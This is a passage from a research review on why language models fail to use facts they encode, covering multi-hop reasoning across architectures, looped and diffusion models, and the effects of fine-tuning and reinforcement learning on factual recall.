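| One fact, no unrelated text | 99–100% | 99–100% | 20% |
| One fact, 500 unrelated tokens | at least 99.5% | 95–98% | 20% |
| One fact, 2,000 unrelated tokens | above 97% | at most 68% | 20% |
| Two facts, no unrelated text | about 50% | within 5 points of guessing | 33% |

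The smaller models of every design, including Llama, also stayed within five points of guessing on the two-hop question. The largest Llama models scored 50%, which is still modest, since a model would score the same by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. Worked examples in the prompt did not noticeably help, and neither did replacing the birth years with other kinds of fact.

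Allen-Zhu also trained hybrids outside the 64 runs. Some alternated attention layers with linear ones, some ran both in parallel, and some used learned gates. None answered two-hop questions reliably. Allen-Zhu reports only this outcome, without sizes or scores, so the result is weak evidence about any particular hybrid.

These results show that models other than transformers also have difficulty combining two facts without written steps. Architecture may still matter, because the designs can't be ranked by scores this close to guessing, as Allen-Zhu points out. Differences did appear in earlier experiments on much smaller models, with fewer than 100 million weights, that trained on many examples of the skill itself. A transformer with Canon layers quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on an artificial multi-hop task, while the linear models struggled to reach 99% even on questions with one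 or two steps.

The birth years were also in the prompt, so the test does not measure whether models can use facts stored in their weights. A design can evidently handle stored facts well even if it handles facts in the prompt poorly, since linear models did better on stored knowledge in the earlier experiments. With Canon layers, they stored about 40% more per weight than transformers, and Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet did about as well as transformers on a task that required manipulating stored knowledge.

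### Information that arrives too late in the prompt

The order of a prompt's parts also affects most of these designs. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave models reading tests with four-option questions, placing the passage either before the question or after the options.

| Model | Design | Passage first | Passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 models | transformer | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.7 points |
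| FalconMamba-7B | state-space | 72.2% | 54.0% | 18.2 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | hybrid | 66.8% | 46.7% | 20.1 points |
| Dream 7B | diffusion | 77.6% | 78.0% | −0.4 points |

Qwen3-Next was evaluated only on the logic test, on which the transformers lost just 6 points on average, so its loss is larger than it appears in the table. When the passage came last, the model did no better than with no passage.

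Ok and Lee attribute the loss to reading from left to right. When the options come before the passage, the model computes the options' hidden states without information from the passage, and only the last position in the prompt can compare the two. Dream also uses text that comes later, so it can update the options' hidden states using the passage. Flan-T5, a transformer that processes the whole prompt in both directions before answering, lost only 2.3 points. The study's BERT-type models lost nothing, but they scored about 22% on questions with four options, so they had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

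These released models were trained differently, so the comparison alone cannot show that reading order is the cause. Changes to the prompt are better evidence, because the weights stay the same. Repeating the options after the passage raised the transformers' accuracy by 8.2 points. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the difference between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points.

This explanation may not apply to stored facts. A passage has a position in the text, and a left-to-right model cannot use it when processing earlier tokens. A fact in the weights has no position in the text, since the same layers process every token. The model may instead be unable to reach the layer that holds the fact, and reordering the prompt does not move a fact to another layer. Dream's results therefore show that it can use a passage wherever it appears, but not that it can combine two facts from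 memory.

State-space models show a failure closer to the depth argument, though again with information in the prompt. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models had to keep only one number in memory, yet they often failed. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

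Each layer in Mamba uses a token's own hidden state to compute a gate, which controls how much of that token enters the memory. Yarden and colleagues used probes to find when the hidden states distinguished the right entry from the others. This took one or two layers with the mark, but without it the signal took nearly ten layers to reach full strength, and the gates began to reflect the signal only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already processed the text. When the researchers copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from the marked prompt into the unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. So information can arrive too late in the stack without attention being the cause.

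### The same models with facts in the prompt and in memory

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested both sources of knowledge in the same models. It covered 15 open models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, all with thinking turned off. Its main results on known facts concern three of these models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

The questions, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", combine facts from Wikidata. In the memory condition, the researchers used a question only if the model could recall each individual fact in it. In the prompt condition, they stated the facts under invented names, so that memory could not help, and mixed in 16 similar chains of facts as distractors.

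All three models joined two facts from the prompt 100% of the time, and three facts at least 94% of the time. From memory, they joined two facts only 37 to 64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. Kimi joined six facts from the prompt 29% of the time, while the other two models performed at chance. When the prompt stated the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, accuracy on six facts was between 36 and 71%.

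The models could therefore follow a chain of two facts, and they knew both facts, but they often failed when they had to recall them from memory. The depth argument can explain this, because attention can reach a fact in the prompt from many layers, while a stored fact is available only in the layers that hold it. The data view can explain it too, if training rarely used those facts as a second step. The memory scores may even be too high, because Detkov and colleagues removed questions whose first and last items had a direct link in Wikidata but, unlike Yang and colleagues, did not search training text for such links.

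Facts in the prompt are not always easy to combine. In another test, the models received a list of the connections in a network of 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. The three main models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99 to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. The other 12 models showed the same pattern. This task is harder than following a chain of named relations, because the model must also exclude the given point's direct neighbours.

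The study covers a range of model sizes but is less informative about architecture, because Detkov and colleagues do not describe the models' designs. The recent large DeepSeek and Kimi models are mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks in a layer. Information still moves up through the layers once, so the depth argument applies to them unchanged. The Nemotron name covers both ordinary transformers and hybrids, such as the Nemotron-H model that Hoang and colleagues tested. Detkov and colleagues do not say which kind their Nemotron Ultra is. If it is a hybrid, the difference between prompt and memory extends to at least one hybrid.

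### Designs that reuse their layers

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, run the same layers several times. This should remove the gap if the only cause is that facts are stored in layers that are too early. Zhang and colleagues' looped model did answer most questions about facts that were absent from its two-hop training.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit comes from reusing layers or just from more computation. They trained small models on an artificial world of the same size. The test questions combined facts that had appeared only separately in training. A four-layer transformer that ran once failed completely. The same four layers learned to answer some of these questions when they ran twice, and learned much faster when they ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much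 computation as four layers run twice, but it never learned to answer the questions, however long it trained. Its hidden states contained the bridge entity, but the model could not use it to reach the second fact.

Fu and colleagues made the comparison harder for looping by giving the ordinary model twice as many separate layers, and so about twice as many weights to store facts in. On new questions about entities that had appeared in two-hop training, it scored below 20%, against 71% for the looped model. Their repaired design, DiscoLoop, passes more than the hidden state H from one loop to the next. It adds a weighted average of token embeddings:

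H̃ = H + α · norm(p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …)

Here Wᵢ is the embedding of token i, pᵢ is the probability the model would assign to that token if it had to answer at this point, and α sets the strength of the addition. If the first loop has found the bridge entity, the second loop receives something close to that entity's ordinary input embedding. DiscoLoop reached about 95% on facts written as English sentences, even for entities that had never appeared in two-hop training. The plain looped model mostly failed on these.

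Together, these experiments show that architecture can cause the gap, at least under their training conditions, which are far from ordinary pretraining. Kohli and colleagues represented each entity by a single token and trained their models to predict only the final answer. The models memorised the training set in about a hundred epochs but needed thousands to combine reserved facts. When Zhang and Chen trained looped models to predict every token, as language models do, the benefit of looping largely disappeared.

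More loops can also extend reasoning to longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained models on questions with up to 12 steps, and the best models could answer questions with 19 steps when they ran more loops at test time. Beyond a certain number of loops, however, the models' confidence in the right answer fell, and they did worse on the longest chains.

#### Looped models at the scale of real language models

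Ouro, a family of looped language models, is a more realistic case. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes the family's two models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights in stacks of 24 and 48 layers and were pretrained on about 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model normally runs its stack four times for every token.

The original study, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), includes a controlled test with small models. Looped and ordinary models with the same number of weights stored almost exactly the same amount of knowledge, but the looped models were better at a synthetic task that required manipulating it. We would expect this result if looping helps a model use facts but doesn't help it store them.

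The released Ouro models are harder to compare with other language models because their training was unusual as well. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), they began pretraining with eight runs of the stack per token, continued with four, then went through three more stages. In that paper's own, simpler recipe, ordinary transformers also go through the same stages on the same data, so they can serve as controls.

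*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) looks for the second lookup inside Ouro. In attention, a token uses a list of numbers called a query to search the earlier text. The researchers moved queries from a later loop into an earlier one. They first tested simple questions whose facts were in the prompt, such as "What color is in Bob's box?" A query taken from another question tended to direct the search through that question's bridge entity instead of copying its answer. On natural two-hop questions, the same kind of transfer helped the larger model less and the smaller one not at all. Ouro may therefore pass a search from loop to loop, but most of the evidence concerns facts given in the prompt.

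Fu and colleagues also tried DiscoLoop in ordinary pretraining, training models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens. It averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for plain looping. The gain is small, and none of the benchmarks isolates the ability to combine stored facts.

#### Feeding written thoughts back to the early layers

A model can also return information to its early layers without repeating the whole stack. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) added two small modules to Qwen2.5 models. While the model processes a question, one module writes short thoughts from the model's late layers. The other compresses these thoughts and adds them to the hidden states of the next tokens at an early layer.

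On two-hop questions that relied on stored knowledge, the modified model scored 43.05%. The same base model scored 31.92% when fine-tuned to answer directly and 43.07% when fine-tuned to write out its steps. The new route to the early layers thus helped about as much as writing out the steps. But both methods still got more than half of the answers wrong, so a better route cannot fix most of the remaining errors. The models may lack some of the necessary facts or have trouble recalling them. The modified model also learned from worked-out intermediate steps, which the direct-answer model did not receive, so the gain is not purely architectural.

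#### Closing the same gap without changing the design

If a standard transformer can learn to combine reserved facts, its design does not make the gap unavoidable. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) changed only the training examples of an eight-layer GPT-2-style model. They presented each individual fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front that moved it to the position where the second step of a two-hop question occurs. The model never trained on a two-hop question about the reserved facts, yet it eventually answered such questions with full accuracy, compared with near zero when trained on the original examples.

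The model also failed if only the reserved facts appeared in the new format, or if the training contained no two-hop questions. The ordinary facts seem to have connected the new format to a skill that the model was learning from the two-hop questions. When only some of the reserved facts appeared in the new format, the model learned to combine only some of them.

The main experiment used an artificial world of only 200 entities, and there is no obvious way to put every fact in the right position in real text. Still, the experiment shows that training data can replace looping in a task where Kohli and colleagues found looping necessary. Neither architecture nor training data therefore has to explain the whole gap.

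### Diffusion models and reversed facts

Diffusion language models are the natural test for the reversal curse. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so during training it sometimes has to predict a name from the description that follows it, which left-to-right training never requires.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, report that masked diffusion models show the reversal curse much less. They argue that filling in blanks doesn't fully explain this, because completing "___ is B" is a different task from completing "B is ___", where the name and the description have changed places. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training on the forward order also strengthens connections that the model can use for the reverse question, so a small training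 step that reduces the forward error tends to reduce the reverse error too. Experiments with one-layer models and with two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, showed the patterns the theory predicts.

The benefit may come from the training task more than from the design. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used four tests of reversal to compare two ways of training models to fill in hidden tokens, one of which used the decoder-only design of ordinary language models. Both could overcome the reversal curse, but only if training made the model predict the item that the reversed question would later ask for. A model that reads in both directions would therefore still fail if it never had to predict that item during training.

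Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single stored fact that a model could use in either direction, but found little evidence of one. Distances between hidden states and probe results suggested that the models stored the forward and reverse directions as separate entries. This fits poorly with the shared connections in the theory of Jeon and colleagues, although the two studies examined different models, and partly shared connections could exist alongside separate entries. If the entries are mostly separate, better answers to reversed questions don't show that a model could also use the fact as a step in a longer chain, which would need a separate test.

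## Whether the gap survives a change of training pipeline

A training pipeline affects which facts a model stores, how easily it can retrieve them and how it words its answers. Models store most of their facts during pretraining. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training left facts in the same locations, although it adapted their representations and added some new ones. Comparing a model before and after each post-training stage can therefore show how training changes the use of knowledge while the stored facts stay roughly the same.

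### Base models and their post-trained versions

The widest comparison of this kind concerns grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* uses 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in a pair differ in one word form, such as "acts" and "act", and only one is grammatical. In the direct test, a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the question test, the model gets both sentences in a prompt and has to answer which is correct. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model from each family, where guessing would score 50%.

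| Model | Direct, base | Direct, post-trained | Question, base | Question, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2% | 79.5% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6% | 76.1% | 84.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 79.2% | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7% | 74.6% | 55.0% | 54.8% |

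All six base models do better on the direct test than on the question test, so post-training does not create the gap. Languages with a large gap before post-training also tend to have a large one afterward. However, base models have had little training in following instructions, so they may fail the question test because of its format. Llama's 54.5% is close to guessing, so it is weak evidence about Llama's knowledge of grammar.

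On average, the gap shrinks from 11.8 to 8.7 points after post-training because the models' direct score falls by 3.5 points, while their score on the question falls by only half a point. In Gemma 4, the direct score falls so far that the gap reverses. A smaller gap can therefore mean that a model has lost some of its measured knowledge, rather than that it has become better at answering the question.

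Part of that loss may come from the test, because the researchers gave base models bare sentences but gave post-trained models the same sentences inside a chat template, which may make the probabilities of isolated sentences less informative. Gemma 4 lost 14.5% of the pairs after post-training and gained 2.9%, and its base version had preferred the right sentence less strongly in the pairs it lost. Small disturbances from any source would produce this pattern. The developers have not documented their post-training recipes, so the comparison cannot explain why Gemma 4 lost so much more than Qwen 3.5.

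### One pipeline followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

OLMo's developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which allow comparisons within a single pipeline. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on OLMo 3 to separate true statements from false ones. With a million labelled examples, the probe's error on the 7-billion-weight model fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. Post-training lowered the error further, however many labels the probe had. The signal of truth in the hidden states therefore becomes clearer throughout the pipeline, and the gap widens if the model's answers improve more slowly than that signal.

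Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared a probe's answers with the model's own during pretraining. They gave Pythia-1.4B, another model with public checkpoints, a list of six people and their tasks, then distracting text, and asked for one person's task. Early in training, the model got 330 of 400 questions wrong, and the probe found the right task in 23% of those cases. By the end of training, the model got 272 wrong, and the probe found the right task in 83% of those. By this measure, the gap grew while the model's answers improved.

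A separate test with new wording weakens that conclusion. It compared a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state with one trained on the scores the model gave to the possible answers. When the finished model answered wrongly, neither classifier was clearly better, so the test found no information in the hidden state that was missing from the scores. This agrees with Villuri and colleagues' finding that the output often contains more information than the chosen answer shows. The prompt contained the facts, so the experiment does not measure how well the model recalls them from its weights.

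Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested OLMo 2 at each stage of post-training. A probe fitted once gave different results from one refitted at every checkpoint. A drop in an old probe's accuracy may therefore mean only that training has changed how the model represents the information.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked three successive versions of OLMo 3 7B for biographies of 500 real people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The first version came from supervised fine-tuning, the second from preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones, and the third from reinforcement learning.

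| After this stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

The share of supported claims rises by 21 points, but the final version makes only about 5% more supported claims than the first. Most of the improvement comes from OLMo making fewer than half as many unsupported claims, largely because it declines to write about many people. On a second set of topics, where refusals stayed rare, the share rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%. The later stages made OLMo more cautious, but these figures give little sign that it could use many more of its facts. The comparison leaves out the base model, so it cannot show what supervised fine-tuning did.

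### New facts that disturb old ones

In 2024, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know made it answer wrongly about facts it had known. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this result and looked for the cause. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered a simple question about it correctly, such as what the capital of a country is, and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known.

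Accuracy on those other facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%, so the new facts must have caused the decline, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on the countries of invented places and measured how much it forgot about real ones. Some invented places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. Partly realistic names caused intermediate amounts of forgetting. The realistic names and the codes both took up capacity and both rewarded the model for answering, so the difference can't be explained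 by the model running out of capacity or learning to answer regardless of its stored knowledge.

The team explains this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a key k, which is its internal representation, and each answer has an output direction u. When training links a new subject to answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject changes by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the size of the training step, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two lists of numbers point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan as well, because the two names have similar keys. A random code has a key unlike Milan's, so the last factor is small and Milan keeps its answer.

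The damage is avoidable. Updating only the attention layers preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, cut the drop in accuracy to about 2 points while the model still learned the new facts. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples lowered accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, so the effect may be much smaller in practice than in the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts. The team tested only whether models could produce the old facts, and acknowledges that some of them may still be in the weights.

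The fine-tuning method matters too. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) put the two facts needed to answer each two-hop question into separate LoRA adapters. Models that combined the adapters got fewer than 10% of the questions right.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Fine-tuning can also lower a score without affecting the facts a model holds. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions, with sample answers that included an explanation. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general trivia questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. A test that asked about the same facts in both formats showed the same contrast.

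Most of the apparent gap between intact recognition and much-reduced recall came from the model's habit of explaining its answers, which it had presumably learned from the medical examples. TriviaQA scoring requires an exact match, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence counts as wrong. The team read 300 answers that had been right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards, and in 77% of them the problem was the format or too many words. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300.

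The same explanation does not fit Kaplan and colleagues' results, because their model had already learned the right format when its accuracy began to fall. Fine-tuning can evidently either disrupt a model's existing knowledge or change only the wording of its answers, and an exact-match score alone does not show which has happened.

Training also affects whether a model attempts an answer. Becker and colleagues split the responses in an instruction dataset into single claims and tested which ones the base version of Qwen 3 4B could recall by asking it questions about each. They then trained three models on the same prompts, the first with only factual claims that the base model could recall, the second with an equal mix, and the third with only claims it could not recall. When asked to write 500 biographies, the models refused 214, 13 and 4 of them respectively, although all three had trained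 on the same number of refusals. The share of supported claims was 51.8% for the first model and about 39% for the others. Training a model to state things it does not know seems to teach it to guess, which adds errors without removing any knowledge.

### Reinforcement learning for recall with thinking

Developers usually use mathematics and code to train models to think. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether the resulting models also think well when they need to remember a fact. They first compared three open models with thinking on and off. Olmo-3-7B-Think and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were trained with reinforcement learning. The third, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, was distilled, meaning it learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks included Natural Questions, which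 consists of real Google searches, and MATH, which consists of competition problems.

| Model | TriviaQA, off | TriviaQA, on | Natural Questions, off | Natural Questions, on | MATH, off | MATH, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 30.7% | 25.9% | 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% | 71.6% | 85.8% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 65.5% | 64.9% |

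Thinking helped the two larger models considerably and the distilled one hardly at all. This doesn't show that distillation is the cause, because the distilled model is also much smaller and knows far fewer of the answers. It also solved as many MATH problems with thinking off as with it on, so it was probably still reasoning in its visible answer when thinking was off, as Lei and colleagues found with other models.

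Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by a further 0.8 points on average across these models and GPT-5.2, but did not consistently help on MATH. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models do not, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling a fact.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model thought before answering, but the reward depended only on the answer and its formatting. The model received 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly, 0.5 if it contained the reference among other words, and 0 otherwise. It lost 0.1 if it left out the required answer tags.

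The researchers scored the results in two ways. Exact match accepts only the reference answer. For the more lenient score, a second model picks out the one answer the response gives as final, and a program checks whether that answer contains the reference.

| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Lenient score, before | Lenient score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
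| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (two-hop questions) | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 71.5% | 74.5% | – | – |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27 points and the lenient score by 10. Before training, the model often wrote answers like "It was New Zealand" where the reference was "New Zealand". Such answers earned half the reward, so training pushed the model towards giving only the name. Most of the rise in exact match probably reflects this change in form. The effect is clearest on SimpleQA, where exact match improved significantly but the small rise in the lenient score could be chance.

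The 10-point rise on TriviaQA is harder to attribute to the form of the answers. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning, without reinforcement learning, raised the lenient score only to 63.8%. Fine-tuning on the bare answers left it at about 26%, well below the untrained model's score with thinking off. Smaller gains on question sets from other sources show that some of the improvement carries over. Ma and Hewitt do not describe a check for facts that appear in both the training and test questions, so the model may have learned some of the TriviaQA answers during training.

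The thinking did not visibly improve. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many of the corrected cases the right answer appeared sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to an author called Abdul Hamid, while the trained model immediately answered Rudyard Kipling.

### Reinforcement learning without thinking

If training often makes the right answer come sooner, a model may be able to improve without thinking at all. *Beyond Reasoning* trained Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions directly. The researchers removed every test question about a fact in the training set to keep the models from learning the test answers. Another model judged whether each answer was correct, so exact wording mattered less.

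Accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions and by 6 to 11 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, it rose or fell by less than one point. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave much smaller gains on the first two sets. Models trained on one set of questions also improved on the others, apart from SimpleQA. This makes it less likely that they had only learned what kind of answer a particular set requires.

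Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among the questions from Natural Questions that a model first answered wrongly, training corrected about half of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6 to 13% of those with none. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones. Training thus seems to increase the probability of answers that the models could already produce occasionally, although some successes in 256 attempts will be lucky guesses.

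When the reward required an exact match, the gain on Natural Questions shrank sharply, to between 1 and 4 points, apparently because the models were rewarded too rarely. The lack of progress on SimpleQA could have the same cause, since the models initially answered at most about 5% of its questions correctly. Alternatively, the models may never have stored most of the facts it tests.

### Knowledge arranged in hierarchies

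A model can recall some facts by working down a hierarchy. In a system of medical codes, 57.95 stands for replacing a urinary catheter, and a model can find that entry by recalling the chapter, then the group of codes around 57, then the code itself. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same series on questions of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 24 points on medical codes. When the prompt told both models to work down the hierarchy, the lead shrank to 7.5 points, mostly because V3 improved. V3 must therefore have held much of the information already, although the multiple-choice options also help a model that remembers only part of the hierarchy.

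On questions about the nearest shared category of two patent codes, V3 was better than R1 at recalling short paths and worse at recalling longer ones, though each path length had only 20 questions. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B did worse on medical codes than both the chat and reasoning versions. In most of the wrong answers that the researchers read, it used phrases such as "wait" but kept its first guess. These released models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparisons cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the advantage.

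The team's controlled experiment comes closer. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large text collection. They then tested it on facts whose subject and answer often appeared together there, but which the model had failed to produce in three attempts. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so learning typical answers for one would not help with the other. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy from 0 to 10.1%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 1.0%.

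Most of the difference came from generating new answers throughout training. The model reached 9.6% when it repeatedly generated answers and trained only on the correct ones, but only 2.4% when it generated the answers once at the start. Penalising wrong answers therefore added little. *Beyond Reasoning* reached a different conclusion, because its models gained much less on Natural Questions from repeated training on correct answers than from full reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different questions and models, and neither explains the disagreement.

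### Better access, better guessing or new learning

Reinforcement learning could raise a recall score because the model retrieves stored facts more easily, guesses better, or learns the answers from the training questions. *Beyond Reasoning* addressed the last possibility by removing test facts that also appeared in the training questions. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues addressed it by using different relations for training and testing.

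Guessing is harder to rule out. If the training facts in the Qwen3-8B experiment were absent from pretraining, the model could earn rewards only by guessing or by working answers out from other information, so it may have become better at doing so. A useful control would test the trained model on two groups of equally guessable facts, one that the base model encodes and one that it does not. Better access should help only with the encoded facts, while better guessing should help with both groups. WikiProfile's article-continuation task could sort the facts, but none of these three reinforcement learning studies used such a control.

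A second control changes the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on arithmetic problems with randomly assigned rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training, the next stage, which uses more selective data. Both trained on the same responses with the same rewards. Because the rewards carry no information about which answers are right, any improvement must come from what the model already has, from the prompt or from the act of training.

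| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

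The average gains are modest and the best runs are unusual, so random rewards are not a reliable way to train a model. But they show that a model can sometimes improve greatly without any information about correctness. In another comparison, two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when rewarded for correct answers. A model's performance after a little training depends on its earlier pipeline in ways that its current score does not show.

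These results concern arithmetic, not recall. Running the same control on factual questions would show how much of the gain in recall depends on rewarding correct answers. Another run that rewards only short, properly tagged answers, whether right or wrong, would measure how much answer length and tagging contribute to Ma and Hewitt's results.

### Pipeline changes that nobody has isolated

No published study appears to have applied several complete post-training recipes to one base model and measured encoding and recall after each. The grammar study says this experiment is needed to explain the differences between its model families. Pretraining studies have isolated the effect of varied wording only in small models trained on invented facts. Mao and colleagues' checkpoints come from one continuous run, so the later one differs in both the amount and the kind of text it was trained on.

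The effect of distillation is particularly hard to isolate because the available comparisons mix it with other differences. The thinking and ordinary chat versions of OLMo 3 don't provide a cleaner comparison, because the chat version is a later branch of the same recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the chat version started from a checkpoint already trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two stronger models.

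The same family also includes models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code and other tasks. Comparing the mathematics version with the base model on WikiProfile would show whether the usual kind of reasoning training improves recall. The controlled gains so far all come from training on factual questions, and the released reasoning models differ from their chat versions in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reasoning training.

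## What evidence would show that the gap is general

Calling the knowing–using gap general could mean that every model family has it, that it is about equally large in all of them, or that it has the same cause everywhere. None of these claims implies the next. For example, *Inside-Out* found a gap four times as large in Gemma as in Llama. Two families with equal gaps could also have them for different reasons, if one stores facts in layers where it cannot use them and the other was trained on too few examples that combine facts. Researchers would need to test a large sample of families to show that the gap occurs everywhere. They would need a common measure to compare its size, and experiments that change the models or their training to find its cause.

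### How many families are enough

Suppose researchers draw k families at random, independently of one another, and find the gap in all of them. If a share p of all families has the gap, this happens with probability pᵏ. The 95% lower bound on the share is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/k)

If a study finds the gap in all three model families it tests, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of families with the gap is 37%. Even if 63% of families had no gap, a study of three would find it in all three about one time in twenty. Finding the gap in all of five families raises the bound to 55%, and in all of ten, to 74%. Reaching 95% takes 59 families with no exceptions, or 93 with one.

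This calculation is only useful if the test can fail to find a gap. WikiProfile's scoring rules produce a gap even in a model that does equally well on every task, so researchers using them could find a gap in 59 families out of 59 and learn very little. Researchers also need to decide beforehand how large a gap has to be to count, because with enough questions even a gap of half a percentage point becomes statistically significant.

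Researchers cannot sample model families at random. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that developers build models for commercial or research purposes, and that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. Studies of hidden states are further limited to models with public weights.

### How similar the sizes are

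The three families in *Inside-Out* show how little a small sample says about size. Given the relative gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, the average of 40% that Gekhman and colleagues report implies about 49% for Mistral. The standard deviation of the three figures is 22.9 points. With three values, the 95% interval for the mean across families is

40 ± 4.30 × 22.9 / √3 = 40 ± 57

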